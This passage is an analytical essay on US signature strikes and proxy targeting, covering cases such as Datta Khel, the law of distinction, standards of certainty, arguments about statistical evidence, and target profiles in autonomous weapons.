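# Signature strikes and proxy targeting: how attacks meet their criteria and still hit civilians

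## What signature strikes are and how they began

In a signature strike, the attacker does not know the targets' names and chooses them because their behaviour, movements or phone records fit a pattern associated with fighters. The best-documented cases come from the US Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, where looser rules made such attacks possible in 2008. Since 2025 the United States has used related reasoning to target boats at sea.

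One such strike hit Datta Khel, in the tribal area of North Waziristan, at about 10.45 on the morning of 17 March 2011. Several dozen men were sitting in two circles, discussing payment for the rights to a chromite mine. It was the second day of a jirga, a traditional assembly for settling disputes, and the Pakistani military had given permission for it ten days before. According to Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction from satellite images and witness statements, missiles from a US drone immediately killed at least 43 civilians.

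US officials gave a different account. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, quotes one who described the dead as heavily armed men, some with clear al-Qaeda connections, who all "acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants". Associated Press reporters concluded after extensive field research that only four of those present appeared to be Taliban. A Pakistani intelligence official gave a similar count, four fighters and 29 elders and tribesmen, to Pir Zubair Shah, a journalist born in Waziristan, who called the attack a signature strike.

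These accounts disagree much more about who died than about what a camera would have recorded. The reporter Jonathan Landay points out in *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders* that militants and ordinary tribesmen in the region dress the same, and that carrying a weapon is an old Pashtun custom. From above, a council of armed men with a few Taliban among them probably looks a lot like a gathering of fighters.

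### Signatures, names and telephones

A signature is a set of observable traits that an attacker treats as a sign that someone is a lawful target. The traits can be a person's behaviour, travel, phone use or associates. A 2012 Washington Post report, excerpted by Common Dreams (2012), described signatures as patterns of behaviour that agencies detect through intercepted signals, human sources and aerial surveillance.

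The alternative is a personality strike, an attack on a named person identified beforehand. The CIA used both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011). For a personality strike, the agency tracked someone already on a "kill list", whereas for a signature strike it watched a group, by drone video and other means, until officials were satisfied that the people in it were plotting or carrying out attacks on American troops or interests.

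The US government never published its list of signatures. ProPublica assembled one for Pakistan from what officials, mostly anonymous, had told the press between 2008 and early 2013. It includes assembling a car bomb, travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, consorting with known militants, and being part of a large group of armed men. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, spoke of armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave a much cruder definition, a male between 20 and 40. Building a car bomb is strong evidence that someone is a militant, while Munter's definition, which may have been sarcastic, fits a large part of the population.

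Every item on that list is a proxy, something measurable that people use in place of what matters. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for learning, which they cannot count directly. Here the signature is a proxy for lawful-target status, since a drone's camera can pick up rifles and trucks but not membership of an armed group.

Some signatures come from a "pattern of life", a record of the routines of a person or place that analysts build up by watching for days or weeks. Geographical Imaginations, a geography blog, reports that signature strikes often follow from such patterns, more often than they are sudden responses to an imminent threat. Much of the other information used in signatures comes from phones. Metadata are records about communications (who called whom, when, where and from which handset) without the content of the calls. A selector is an identifier, such as a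 phone or SIM number, that an intelligence agency uses to track a user.

The line between personality strikes and signature strikes is blurrier than the official categories suggest, as an air strike in Afghanistan's Takhar province shows. On 2 September 2010 the NATO-led force announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy shadow governor. The researcher Kate Clark, whose investigation Geographical Imaginations summarises, found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, the election agent of a parliamentary candidate, and that nine campaign workers had died with him. "We were targeting the telephones," one of her sources said. The force insisted that it had hit the right man. The attack counted as a personality strike because the military had a name and a file, but it relied on a phone to identify the target.

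### From Pakistan to Yemen

Until 2008, American operators in Pakistan had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before firing. In the first weeks of that year, President George W. Bush's national security advisers relaxed the rule. Dawn, citing the New York Times, reported that operators could now hit a convoy that had the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. The threshold fell again that summer. "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it," said a Bush administration official quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, describing the new standard.

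Barack Obama inherited the practice and apparently did not realise at first that he had authorised it. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not always know who they were, and Obama replied that this was not good enough for him. He still let the practice continue, and the campaign grew. Airwars' *The Bush Years* counts 51 CIA strikes in Pakistan from 2004 until Bush left office in January 2009. The classified US intelligence reports that Landay obtained list 95 in the twelve months to September 2011.

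Few of the dead were leaders. Reuters' *The drone affair* (2010) used US government data to calculate that the CIA had killed about twelve low-level fighters for every mid-to-high-level one since the summer of 2008. Landay's classified reports put the total killed in the year to September 2011 at up to 482. They assessed at least 265 of these people as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists, none of them senior al-Qaeda leaders. News accounts from the same months named six top al-Qaeda leaders among the dead. Press-based counts also show few leaders. The Long War Journal, a website that tracks the strikes, classed 2.2 per cent of the 801 militants killed in 2010 as significant figures. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism analyst, told a Senate committee in 2013 that he could confirm the deaths of 55 militant leaders in Pakistan since 2004.

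These figures show how much the CIA relied on signatures. If it had no name for most of the people it killed, then the case for calling them fighters rested on what they did, where they went and whom they met. The figures are not a count of wrongful deaths, because the law of war permits attacks on foot soldiers, and an unnamed man may well be one.

The agency's own records still don't identify many of these people after their deaths. NBC News showed classified assessments of 114 strikes, and Micah Zenko's *Refining the Obama Administration’s Drone Strike Narrative* notes that they label a quarter of the dead "other militants". The assessments record one civilian death, a figure that Zenko, a policy analyst, finds plausible only if the government counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant. Landay's reports also list only one civilian death for the year to September 2011,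 on 22 April. The Datta Khel strike fell in that year, though his reports did not cover every strike.

The Datta Khel attack caused an argument inside the administration. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the summer of 2011 the White House gave the State Department more say over each strike and promised to tell Pakistan before hitting especially large groups. The share of significant figures among the dead then rose to 5.5 per cent (13 of 235). A congressional aide who spoke to the paper did not think much had changed.

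Signature strikes spread next to Yemen. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command had asked in 2011 for authority to conduct them there, but the White House refused, partly because it feared that Yemeni sources would steer it into killing people who posed no direct threat to the United States. In April 2012 it partly relented. Entous, Gorman and Barnes (2012) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the CIA and the command could now attack unnamed people whose activities made them high-value targets or who were plotting against American and Western interests. One defence official called this "signature lite". Groups of foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government remained off limits, as the Associated Press (2012) also reported. A Yemeni intelligence official told Entous and colleagues that "Every Yemeni is armed" and asked how the Americans would tell suspected militants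 from other people with guns.

### The official case

Officials seldom defended signature strikes in public, because the government did not admit to them. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, gave the fullest account of the drone programme in April 2012, but he described personality strikes, operations against a "specific individual" whom the government had identified with high confidence. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA when the rules loosened in 2008, gave the most direct defence of signature strikes.

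Hayden (2016) argued in *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare* that the strikes worked, thinning the ranks from which al-Qaeda drew its leaders and leaving the leadership nowhere it could think safe. His best evidence is a set of al-Qaeda letters from 2010 that US forces captured in Osama bin Laden's house. In them, a lieutenant reports that the strikes are hurting mid-level commanders and staff, and asks whether to cut back operations so that people can move around less. The writer of another letter complains that 20 fighters died in one place because they had gathered for a holiday against orders. Nobody wrote these letters to persuade Americans, so they are fairly strong evidence that the campaign hurt al-Qaeda, though they don't show how many bystanders it killed. Hayden adds that signature strikes often killed senior men whose presence the CIA suspected without being sure. In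 2011 another official claimed that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes.

Hayden also rejects critics' charge that the attacks were indiscriminate. He says the intelligence behind them always had several independent strands and a long history, and was "near encyclopedic". He concedes errors. In 2006 a strike meant for a one-legged leader of the Haqqani network, a militant group allied with the Taliban, killed a different one-legged man from the same network. In another case the CIA angled its missiles to spare a target's sleeping grandson, but killed the boy anyway. After a bomb killed a woman and children who had run into its path, the agency decided to assign more observers to each strike.

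Outsiders can't easily test the claim about encyclopedic intelligence because the intelligence is secret, but Hayden's own account gives some reason to doubt it. He opens with a dialogue that he calls representative of many missions, in which a commander orders a bomb dropped on two al-Qaeda operatives whom analysts have tracked at length. The commander then tells the crew to kill any military-age males who come out afterwards. The signature for anyone else was therefore sex, apparent age and presence at the site, however much analysts knew about the two operatives.

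In 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*, which counts 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants killed. On those numbers, civilians were between 2 and 5 per cent of the dead. ODNI acknowledged that outside groups put the civilian toll between 200 and just over 900, and attributed the gap to secret intelligence those groups lack and to misinformation in local media. The totals do not separate signature strikes from other strikes. In *Evaluating Michael Hayden’s Defense of CIA Drone Strikes*, Zenko observes that the government had never acknowledged the practice of signature strikes, and that the CIA had at one point renamed it "terrorist attack disruption strike".

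### What a correct match leaves open

Signature strikes must comply with the law of war's rule of distinction, which permits attacks only on fighters and military objectives, never on civilians. A lawful target is a combatant, a member of an armed group with a fighting role, or a civilian for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities. ODNI adds people whom the United States may target in national self-defence, a wider and more disputed category. It also states that a man of military age does not become a combatant by being near a target. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller concluded in 2012 that some signature strikes clearly comply with distinction and others do not.

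Picking targets by signature is a detection problem, like filtering spam from email. A spam filter scores each message on how much it resembles junk and removes everything above a cut-off that someone has set. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 100 of them junk, and the filter removes 110, including 90 of the junk messages. It has missed 10 of the 100 junk messages, a miss rate of 10 per cent, and removed 20 of the 900 good ones, a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Its precision, the share of removed messages that were junk, is 90 out of 110, or 82 per cent. (This is unrelated to how accurately a missile lands.) Lowering the cut-off catches more junk but also removes more good mail.

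Some intelligence programmes score people this way, including SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency ran on phone records. A drone crew watching video usually has no score, but someone still decides how much suspicion is enough, and the same two errors follow.

Filtering can also go wrong in a way that moving the cut-off does not fix. Suppose the user sets the filter to remove every message that mentions a bank transfer, and it removes a note from the landlord about the rent. The filter applied the criterion correctly, because the note does mention a bank transfer, but the user chose the wrong criterion.

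In January 2015, a US strike on an al-Qaeda compound in the Afghanistan–Pakistan border region killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The Wall Street Journal called it a signature strike, in a passage reproduced by the blog emptywheel. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015), Earnest explained that the rules required near certainty that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that no civilians would be harmed. The decision drew on hundreds of hours of surveillance. The staff were right about the compound but wrong about the risk to civilians, and as far as Earnest knew, they had followed the protocols.

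The hostages did not fit any signature themselves, and nobody knew they were inside. Datta Khel is the harder case because, if US officials described the scene accurately, the analysts saw a large group of armed men with some militants among them, and a sharper camera would only have confirmed it. The case raises the question of what follows, for the law and for the people who chose the pattern, when a civilian correctly matches it.

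## What a signature must prove before an attack, and how surely

Whether an attack on people who match a signature is lawful depends on who counts as a target under the law of war and how sure the attacker has to be.

### Who counts as a target

The fullest text of the rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who lays a mine may be attacked while he is laying it, but not three days later when he is back in his field. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and certain militias, and treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives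 are not civilians or civilian objects.

These articles don't require an attacker to know the target's name. Soldiers have always shot at enemies they could not identify by name, and a uniform is also a visible trait used to infer legal status. The problem with signature strikes in Waziristan was that fighters dressed like everyone else, so the attacker had to infer status from some other trait.

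Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, and neither the United States nor Pakistan has ratified it. For wars with armed groups, where signature strikes happen, the main source is customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published a large study of customary law. The ICRC concluded that distinction, civilian immunity and the duty to verify targets all apply in wars with armed groups. It was much less sure about the rule on doubt, which matters most for signature strikes, and found that states had hardly addressed it for such wars.

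Armed groups rarely publish membership lists, and lawyers disagree about who counts as a member. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which is influential but not binding, uses the narrower definition. A member of an armed group loses civilian protection only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. An act counts as direct participation if it is likely to harm the enemy militarily or to kill or injure protected people, causes that harm in a single step, and is meant to support one side against the other. Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front qualifies, but driving it from a factory to a port does not. The guidance also excludes assembling a bomb in a workshop, because someone else still has to plant it. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law,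 has criticised that exclusion. Lawyers therefore disagree even about the car bomb, probably the most incriminating item on ProPublica's list of signatures.

Under the ICRC's guidance, a person's uniform, weapons or conclusive behaviour can show that they have a continuous combat function. Such behaviour includes fighting for an armed group repeatedly in circumstances that suggest a steady role. A signature strike can therefore be lawful even on the narrow view, if the signature is something like repeated participation in attacks.

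The United States counts more people as lawful targets than the ICRC does. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group engaged in hostilities may be attacked, much as a state's soldiers may be. An army cook is a lawful target in a war between states, and on this view so is a cook who belongs to al-Qaeda. The ICRC considers the al-Qaeda cook a civilian unless he also fights. The best argument for the American position is fairness between the sides, since it seems odd for an insurgent cook to have more protection than the cook in the army he opposes. But a uniform identifies the army cook as a member, and where membership is informal, a broad test can easily include someone who only sells the group bread.

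The Manual also lists facts that may indicate membership, including access to safe houses or training camps closed to outsiders, travel on a group's clandestine routes, and travel with its members in remote places. These look a lot like signatures. The required proof is also easier on the American view, because membership is enough, even without a fighting role.

All this assumes that there is a war. Outside war, human rights law governs and permits a state to kill only as a last resort against a threat to life. *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (Heyns, Akande and colleagues) argues that a strike must be lawful under every body of law that applies to it. Neither a valid claim of self-defence against a group nor the consent of the government on whose territory the strike takes place can by itself justify killing a particular person. *Targeted Killing, Unmanned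 Aerial Vehicles and EU Policy* (Bhuta, Kreß and colleagues, 2013) likewise recommends that governments insist on a separate justification under each body of law. If this is right, ODNI's extra category of people whom the United States may target in national self-defence needs further justification, because self-defence only settles whether a state may use force.

### Heller's two questions

Heller (2013) wrote *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* to examine whether signature strikes are legal, a question he said scholars had almost entirely ignored. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he asked two questions about such strikes. The first is legal adequacy, or whether a person who truly has the signature is a lawful target for that reason. The second is evidentiary adequacy, or whether there is enough evidence that this particular person has it. Heller considers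 a signature strike legal only if the answer to both is yes.

A strike lacks evidentiary adequacy if the drone crew mistakes shovels for rifles, and legal adequacy if the crew correctly identifies rifles but fires on civilians because they are carrying them.

Together, the answers to the two questions give a rough estimate of the chance that a person is a lawful target. It is the chance that he has the signature, multiplied by the share of people with the signature who are lawful targets. The estimate is rough because he might lack the signature and still be a fighter. If a crew is 99 per cent sure that a man is armed, and half the armed men in the valley are fighters, it should be about 50 per cent sure that he is a fighter. Heller's test is stricter than this calculation, since he asks whether having the signature is enough in law, not just how often people who have it are lawful targets.

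He applied the test to the signatures reported in the press. Transporting weapons passes, but merely carrying a weapon does not, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. The analyst therefore has to be able to tell a shipment from a personal rifle. The ICRC's guidance would narrow the signature further, to deliveries for a particular operation, because smuggling arms into a general stock is too many steps away from the harm. On the American view, the driver may still be a target if he works for the group.

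A known al-Qaeda compound is also a legally adequate signature, but it identifies an object rather than a person. Under Protocol I, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Heller adds that a compound with mainly civilian uses is a target only while fighters are using it for military purposes. The signature is evidence about the building. Any civilians inside remain civilians, and the attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage under the separate rule of proportionality. The 2015 strike that killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto could therefore rest on a signature that was both correct and legally adequate.

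The signature "military-age men in an area of known terrorist activity" fails because age, sex and place of residence are not part of the definition of a target. Even perfect proof that a man is thirty and lives in North Waziristan does not show that he is a target. Heller called the category of military-age men an unfortunate remnant of the Vietnam War. A reader commenting on his blog post, Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes*, supplied a passage from the memoirs of Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam and later became secretary of state. Powell wrote that if a helicopter crew saw a possible "MAM", or military-age male, who looked remotely suspicious, the pilot would fire in front of him. If the man moved, as a frightened farmer also would, the crew took his movement as evidence of hostile intent and aimed the next burst at him.

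"Consorting" with known militants also fails, because people meet militants for ordinary reasons. They may be their brothers, doctors or creditors, and at Datta Khel militants were involved in a dispute about a mine. An official defending the signature could say that some kinds of contact are much stronger evidence, and I think the Manual's example of travelling with a group's members in remote places is a fair one.

 

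"Consorting" with fighters covers both spending weeks with them in the mountains, which probably means a man is one of them, and drinking tea with them in a bazaar, where he may be anyone.

Heller rejects the signature of armed men travelling in trucks through areas under al-Qaeda control for much the same reason, because local tribesmen there also carry guns and share trucks. Dennis Blair's version, in which the men are heading for the Afghan border, is somewhat better. The ICRC's guidance counts travel to the scene of an attack as part of the attack, so men driving to a raid are lawful targets. The crew carrying out the strike would still need some reason to believe that the men were going to a raid.

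The UCLA report lists the signatures of military-age men, consorting and armed men in trucks as failures of evidence. They are better described as legally inadequate, which fits Heller's abstract, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012). Heller writes that some signature strikes violate the principle of distinction "as a matter of law", while others need evidence that the United States is unlikely to have.

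Whether "facilitating" terrorism makes someone a lawful target depends on how the word is read. Heller would accept attacks on people who guide an armed group, gather military intelligence in enemy territory or supply ammunition during fighting. He would not accept attacks on recruiters, propagandists, financiers or people who give fighters food and lodging, because their help sustains a war without being part of the fighting. Under the American view of membership, some of these people would still be lawful targets if they belong to the group and do not merely help it.

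One reply to Heller is that nobody fires on a single signature. Michael Hayden claimed that several independent strands of intelligence lay behind each strike, and traits that prove little alone can prove a lot together. This is a good argument against judging signatures one by one, but it works only if the strands really are independent and each trait is more common among fighters than among their neighbours. Being male, of military age, armed and in North Waziristan does little to distinguish fighters from civilians, even when all four traits are combined.

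Another reply to Heller is that he was judging newspaper phrases. A commenter on his blog urged caution about treating the words of unnamed officials as the government's position, and another pointed out that counting the dead after a strike is different from choosing whom to strike. Military lawyers apply legal principles before an attack, whatever label the dead get later. Heller answered that a government can't use its own secrecy as a defense, and that until it disavows its officials' statements, critics may take the statements at face value. ODNI's 2016 statement on military-age men was a disavowal of sorts, though it came years after most of the strikes in Pakistan.

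Heller's doubts about evidence are harder to answer. To establish that someone has a fighting role, analysts have to follow him over time and combine intercepted communications with human sources. Low-level fighters rarely merit that effort, and Heller thought that neither intercepts nor human sources were likely to be available in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen. If so, the CIA had the least evidence about the people it was killing in the largest numbers.

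### How much doubt is too much

Article 50(1) sets no threshold of doubt. Some doubt always remains, so a literal reading would make almost any attack unlawful, and states don't read it that way. When Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the rule applied only where substantial doubt remained after commanders had assessed the information reasonably available to them. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that an attack on a person is forbidden if someone with the attacker's information could not reasonably believe him to be a combatant. (Whether a mistaken attacker has committed a crime is a separate question that depends on intent.) Neither test sets a numerical threshold, and Heller names the lack of an international standard of certainty as one of the main obstacles to judging signature strikes.

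American policy has added two more standards, "reasonable certainty" and the stricter "near certainty". US rules of engagement in Iraq required reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one. In 2013, Barack Obama required near certainty for strikes away from conventional battlefields, both that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Donald Trump's first administration lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty in 2017. The New York Times later reported that the administration's rules for some countries kept near certainty of no harm for women and children but often accepted reasonable certainty for adult men. Being a man therefore made someone both more likely to look like a target and less protected as a bystander. Joe Biden restored near certainty in 2022.

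These standards are policy, and a president can replace them at will. The Pentagon's Manual is more durable, but its position on people whose status is in doubt has reversed. In the 2016 edition, the Pentagon denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts by specialists in the law of war, quotes the Pentagon's concern that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians. The reasoning was that fighters would exploit it by hiding among them. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must instead presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

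How much this changed is debatable. "Indicates" is a weak verb, and the Manual calls the presumption a starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment. In announcing the revision, the US Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance". But the revision did shift the burden of proof. If nothing is known about a man except that he is thirty and standing near a compound, a commander who follows the Manual has to treat him as a civilian. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* records that the revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. However, another post in the Lieber Institute series notes that the Manual gives the Defense Department's position, which other parts of the government, including the CIA, need not share.

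The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the presumption between then and late 2026, but the policies around it have loosened considerably. The Hill reported that in early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed he had Trump's approval to ease limits on air strikes and raids. The directive let the military target a wider range of people than the senior leaders on whom earlier rules had focused. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) says Hegseth has since replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams whose job was to limit civilian harm, which the organisation calls a deliberate and systematic weakening of safeguards. These changes seem to leave fewer people in a position to insist on the presumption. A separate order governs the boat strikes.

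These standards set how strong the evidence must be, so how well they protect civilians depends on what the attacker has to prove. Requiring near certainty that a man belongs to al-Qaeda's fighting wing protects civilians well. But a civilian can also be armed and keep company with militants, so if those are the criteria, an attacker can be nearly certain that a man meets them, and be right, even though he is a civilian.

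### Can a pattern justify killing one person?

Some philosophers would say that even if a signature were correct 95 times in 100, that could not justify killing the next man who matches it, because the figure describes everyone who matches rather than him in particular.

The standard example is a criminal case that the legal scholar Charles Nesson devised in 1979. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard, and 24 of them kill a guard while one hides. Nobody can tell which one hid. Each prisoner is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should convict him on that figure alone. Courts do convict on eyewitness testimony, which is often less reliable.

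Applied to targeting, the argument would be that no probability drawn from group traits, however high, is enough to justify killing someone. On this view, killing a person in war requires a justification that applies to him, namely that he is fighting or has a fighting role. A probability drawn from group traits cannot supply that justification, because it would be the same whether he was a fighter or a civilian who shared those traits.

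Few people would deny that the justification has to apply to the individual, since the law of distinction also applies to individuals. The claim that group probabilities are a distinct and inferior kind of evidence is much more controversial. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence rests on generalisations. Even a court's trust in an eyewitness rests on the statistical generalisation that people who see a face in good light are usually right about it.

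In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson had already proposed that eyewitness testimony differs from a statistic because it has a causal link to the fact it supports. A witness remembers the defendant's face because the defendant was there, but the ratio of 24 in 25 has no such link to what any particular prisoner did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher make a related point in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). If the defendant had been innocent, the witness would probably not have picked him out, but the ratio would still have counted against him. They call evidence like the witness's testimony sensitive.

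Sensitivity separates strong signatures from weak ones fairly well. Drone footage of a man firing a mortar would not exist if he had been at home. Munter's signature, a male between 20 and 40, is completely insensitive because a man that age matches it whether or not he is a militant. The signature at Datta Khel was nearly as insensitive, since a jirga of armed tribesmen would have looked much the same from the air with no Taliban present.

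Enoch and his colleagues think sensitivity matters because of incentives, not for its own sake. If courts convicted people on group traits, obeying the law would do little to keep anyone out of prison. The same seems to apply in war. A young man in Waziristan who could be killed for his age and the company he kept gained less safety by refusing to fight, and the law of distinction depends partly on people being safer if they don't fight.

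The obvious objection is that war is not a trial. A court that acquits a guilty prisoner lets a past crime go unpunished, but an attacker who spares a real fighter may be letting him kill someone tomorrow. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, took up the problem in *In Dubious Battle* (2018). He considered a fixed threshold like the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and rejected it in favour of a version of decision theory that gives proper weight to people's rights. In its simplest form the idea is easy to state. If killing a civilian is *k* times as bad as sparing a fighter, then an attack is worth the risk only when the probability *p* that the person is a fighter satisfies

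*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

With *k* at 10, the attacker needs to be about 91 per cent sure, and with *k* at 50, about 98 per cent. The required certainty depends on the stakes, so a man who is apparently about to detonate a bomb may be a permissible target on weaker evidence than a man asleep in a truck.

This simple version leaves out Lazar's argument in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the person was innocent. Someone who fires on weak evidence shows a disregard for the victim that a careful but unlucky attacker does not, so *k* should rise as *p* falls.

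Adil Ahmad Haque, a legal scholar and philosopher, is more suspicious of letting the stakes determine how sure an attacker must be. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he argues that an attacker needs at least a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target, and that a large military gain cannot make up for the lack of that belief. This requirement rules out firing at someone who is probably a civilian, which Lazar's approach could in principle justify if the target were valuable enough.

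For most of the signatures on the reported list, the dispute makes little difference. A trait that picks out fighters half the time fails both Haque's floor and Lazar's calculation for any *k* above 1. The dispute would matter where a crude trait was very accurate, for instance in a valley that almost all civilians had fled. Lazar's calculation might then permit an attack on any man there, while the sensitivity argument would forbid it. That case is also less simple than it looks, because the civilians who stay behind in a war zone tend to be those who could not afford to leave.

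The argument from statistical evidence therefore seems strong against signatures based on age, sex, location and companions, but weak against those based on things people rarely do unless they are fighting. The calculation is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody outside the US government, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows *p* for any of these signatures, since the agency often did not find out who it had killed.

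### Target profiles

The user of an autonomous weapon has to answer both of Heller's questions before anyone has seen the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines such a weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or weight, and it fires when the readings fit a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition includes landmines, whose target profile is little more than weight, but excludes software that recommends targets to a person.

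An autonomous weapon's target profile is a signature in machine-readable form. According to the ICRC, the weapon's performance depends partly on whether everything that fits the profile is a military objective, and on whether the sensors can detect what fits. These are the same tests as legal adequacy and evidentiary adequacy. A drone crew can look again in the last seconds and call off the attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who or what will set it off, or exactly when. The user therefore has to be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

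The ICRC concludes that profiles should cover only targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between the weapon's activation and the strike. Tanks, warships and missiles qualify because they are military objectives by nature. A bus does not, because its status can change while it matches the profile just as well. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service.

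People are even harder to identify by signature. A fighter who drops his rifle to surrender, or who lies wounded, is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian can become one for an hour. The ICRC considers it difficult if not impossible to reconcile profiles of people with the rule of distinction, because human behaviour in war varies endlessly. On a stretch of front line where only soldiers remain, the profile "human being" might pick out combatants almost perfectly, but it would still match the wounded and the surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle without a serious risk of hitting them. Russia, by contrast, defends autonomous weapons in general. In the preparatory debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that they had big advantages and could reduce harm, and that existing law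 was enough.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. By December 2025 their group of experts had provisionally agreed on a definition close to the ICRC's, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In August 2026 the ICRC welcomed the experts' draft report as a basis for a treaty but named two serious gaps. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it omitted an earlier clause restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to restore that clause and to prohibit any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The experts adopted their report on 4 September. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last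 minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal at about two in the morning on the final night was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone from the text.

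According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States had favoured voluntary norms, and the Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Because the text requires consensus, a single government can keep out a ban on profiles of people.

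## How a strike can meet its criteria and still hit civilians

In a signature strike, the signature stands in for lawful-target status. The attacker can't observe either one directly, and relies on readings from sources such as a camera, an intercepted call or an analyst's report. A decision rule then determines whether these readings are enough for a strike, for example by requiring two sources to agree or a score to reach a cut-off. The definition of a lawful target, the signature, the readings and the decision rule can each fail while the other three hold.

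### Where the chain can break

The definition of a target is wrong when it includes people the attacker may not lawfully kill. American and allied forces in Afghanistan kept a list of people to kill or capture, the Joint Prioritized Effects List. *The Takhar Case* (Clark 2014) cites a US Senate investigator who learned in a military briefing that 50 of the 367 people on the list were there because they linked the drug trade with the insurgency. Under the ICRC's guidance, financing a war is not direct participation in it. On this view, a missile strike on a man who smuggled heroin and paid the Taliban would kill a civilian, even if the intelligence proved he had done both and every later step went perfectly.

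The signature fails when civilians have it too, as seems to have happened at Datta Khel.

A strike can meet its criteria and still hit civilians when the attacker misidentifies what the camera shows. In 2010 the crew of a Predator drone followed three vehicles down a mountain road in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Geographical Imaginations recounts that the crew identified cylindrical objects as rifles and adolescents as military-aged males, and took praying as a sign that the people were Taliban. After three hours, helicopters attacked and killed at least 23 people. The crew recognised women and children among the victims only after the smoke had cleared.

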